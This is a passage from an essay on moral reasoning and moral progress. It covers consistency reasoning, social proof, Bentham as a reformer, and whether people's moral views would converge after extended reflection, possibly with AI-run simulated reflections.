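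Kumar and May, in *Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress*, describe *consistency reasoning*, in which someone extends her judgement about one case to another unless she can find a morally relevant difference. For example, a woman who thinks it wrong to support cruelty to dogs may realise that pigs are about as intelligent and feel pain just as much, and conclude that she shouldn't buy pork from factory farms. She can reach this conclusion by comparing the two cases, without a general principle, though she usually needs a friend to point out the similarity.

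They see the same kind of reasoning in the trolley experiments, where people who have condemned pushing often go on to condemn flipping the switch. They also think it contributed to the acceptance of gay people. A very large study by Tessa Charlesworth and Mahzarin Banaji found that anti-gay bias fell by 33% in about a decade. Gay people grow up in families of every kind, and their relatives often get to know and admire them before learning that they are gay. Those relatives could then reason that if there is nothing wrong with this person, there is nothing wrong with gay strangers either. White Americans have had fewer chances to reason this way about Black Americans, because the two groups more often live apart.

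The explanation is plausible, but the fall in bias doesn't establish it. Affection for a gay relative, or a wish to fit in with tolerant friends, could have reduced bias without any inference. Experiments that assign arguments at random give better evidence. In one by Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer, some students in an ethics class studied an argument for vegetarianism and others studied an argument for giving to charity. The researchers tracked the students' meals through vouchers and found that those who had studied the argument for vegetarianism bought slightly more meatless meals over the following weeks, a result they later replicated. The experiment shows that a moral argument can change what people do, but it was not purely a case of consistency reasoning, because the argument applied the principle that causing pain is wrong without a good enough reason.

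Consistency alone doesn't determine which judgement to change. The woman who compares pigs with dogs could restore consistency by concluding that cruelty to dogs is acceptable. She could also decide that pigs on farms do not suffer, and Kumar and May mention evidence that people who want to keep eating meat find reasons to believe something like this. Anna and Ben both reasoned consistently but reached opposite conclusions.

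A difference in confidence may explain why some of these arguments still lead most people to the same conclusion. Suppose the woman always gives up whichever judgement she is less sure of. If her confidence is 9 out of 10 that cruelty to dogs is wrong and 4 out of 10 that factory farming is acceptable, she will give up the second, whichever she considers first. If she is about equally sure of both, the argument she hears first can shift her confidence just enough to decide which one she gives up. If this explanation is right, people's agreement about slavery is only weak evidence that they would eventually agree about charity.

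People also change their views by following each other, which Kumar and May call *social proof*. In one study, café customers who read that 30% of Americans were "starting" to eat less meat ordered more meatless meals than customers who read that 30% made an effort to eat less. Treating other people's choices as evidence can be sensible. But if a thousand people each adopt a view because the others seem to be adopting it, their agreement is much weaker evidence than a thousand independent opinions.

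Some reformers had few people to follow. Jeremy Bentham, who died in 1832, called for the abolition of slavery and equal rights for women, wrote an essay (which he did not publish) in favour of decriminalising homosexual acts, and thought that animals had a claim on human beings because they could suffer. Hardly anyone around him held all of these views, so his principle of counting everyone's pleasure and pain explains them much better than his upbringing does. This is the kind of case the reader who argued with Dai needed, but it is less persuasive because people picked Bentham out afterwards for anticipating what they now believe. A fair count would include his contemporaries who reasoned just as carefully and reached conclusions that nobody now holds.

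### Would agreement survive more reflection?

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether people would converge on a single moral view if they had much more time and help to reflect. They accept that many disagreements are really about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, and better information could bring them together. But MacAskill and Moorhouse think present agreement gives little reason to expect convergence on everything else.

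Much moral agreement concerns things that are useful for almost any purpose. People who think a good life consists of pleasure and people who think it consists of getting what one wants all value health, because illness interferes with both. If people became better at producing exactly what they value, the two groups would want increasingly different things. The first might aim for uniform bliss, in which a person hardly wants anything, and the second might regard that as a poor life.

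They also think that people have done very little moral reflection so far. Two walkers who set out from the same spot in directions one degree apart are about 17 centimetres apart after 10 metres, but about 1.7 miles apart after 100 miles. The comparison shows why present moral agreement proves little about whether people would agree after much more reflection, but it assumes that nothing brings the walkers back together. In computer models of reflective equilibrium, agents moved closer together without all reaching the same view, so the models have not settled whether anything does.

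MacAskill and Moorhouse give another reason to expect divergence if the right view for each person is whatever an idealised version of that person would prefer. They argue that ethics has many "free parameters", and nothing obvious would make different people set them the same way. Two people who both became classical utilitarians would agree that only the total of pleasure minus pain matters, but they would still have to decide which of countless possible experiences are the most pleasant and how to compare them. Carlsmith points out that the procedure for idealising someone also has details to settle.

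But they set a demanding standard for convergence. They ask whether most people would agree closely enough, and care enough, to bring about a future that is nearly as good as possible, and they think a small moral error could lose most of the future's value. Two people could fail that test and still agree in condemning slavery, torture and cruelty for fun. People could also fail it by not acting on a moral view they share, but Dai's doubt is about whether their reasoning approximates one system, whether or not they do what it recommends.

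Advanced artificial intelligence might make the question easier to investigate. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that it could let each person run billions of simulated reflections, from different starting points and with different methods. Someone could run many simulations with the same arguments in different orders and count how often she reached the same conclusion. This would test Dai's first condition more directly than any trolley experiment. Similar conclusions from other people's simulations would be evidence for a shared system. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that different people's reflections would converge, even if nobody made a factual or logical mistake.

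Even if the most careful moral thinkers converged under ideal conditions, their agreement would not establish a mind-independent morality. They might have had similar values to begin with, as people who choose to spend years on moral philosophy may well have. Someone would also have to decide who counts as careful and which conditions are ideal. Admitting only people who already gave everyone's interests equal weight would settle part of the answer in advance. What seems self-evident to such people today might not have seemed so to equally careful thinkers in the seventeenth century.

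These objections damage Huemer's view more than Yudkowsky's, because Yudkowsky's idealised question comes from human minds and need not matter to any other kind of mind. If people from many backgrounds converged, and still converged when the organisers changed the order of the arguments and the rules for choosing participants, that would be strong evidence of a shared human system, even if intelligent beings with a different history would have no reason to care about its recommendations.
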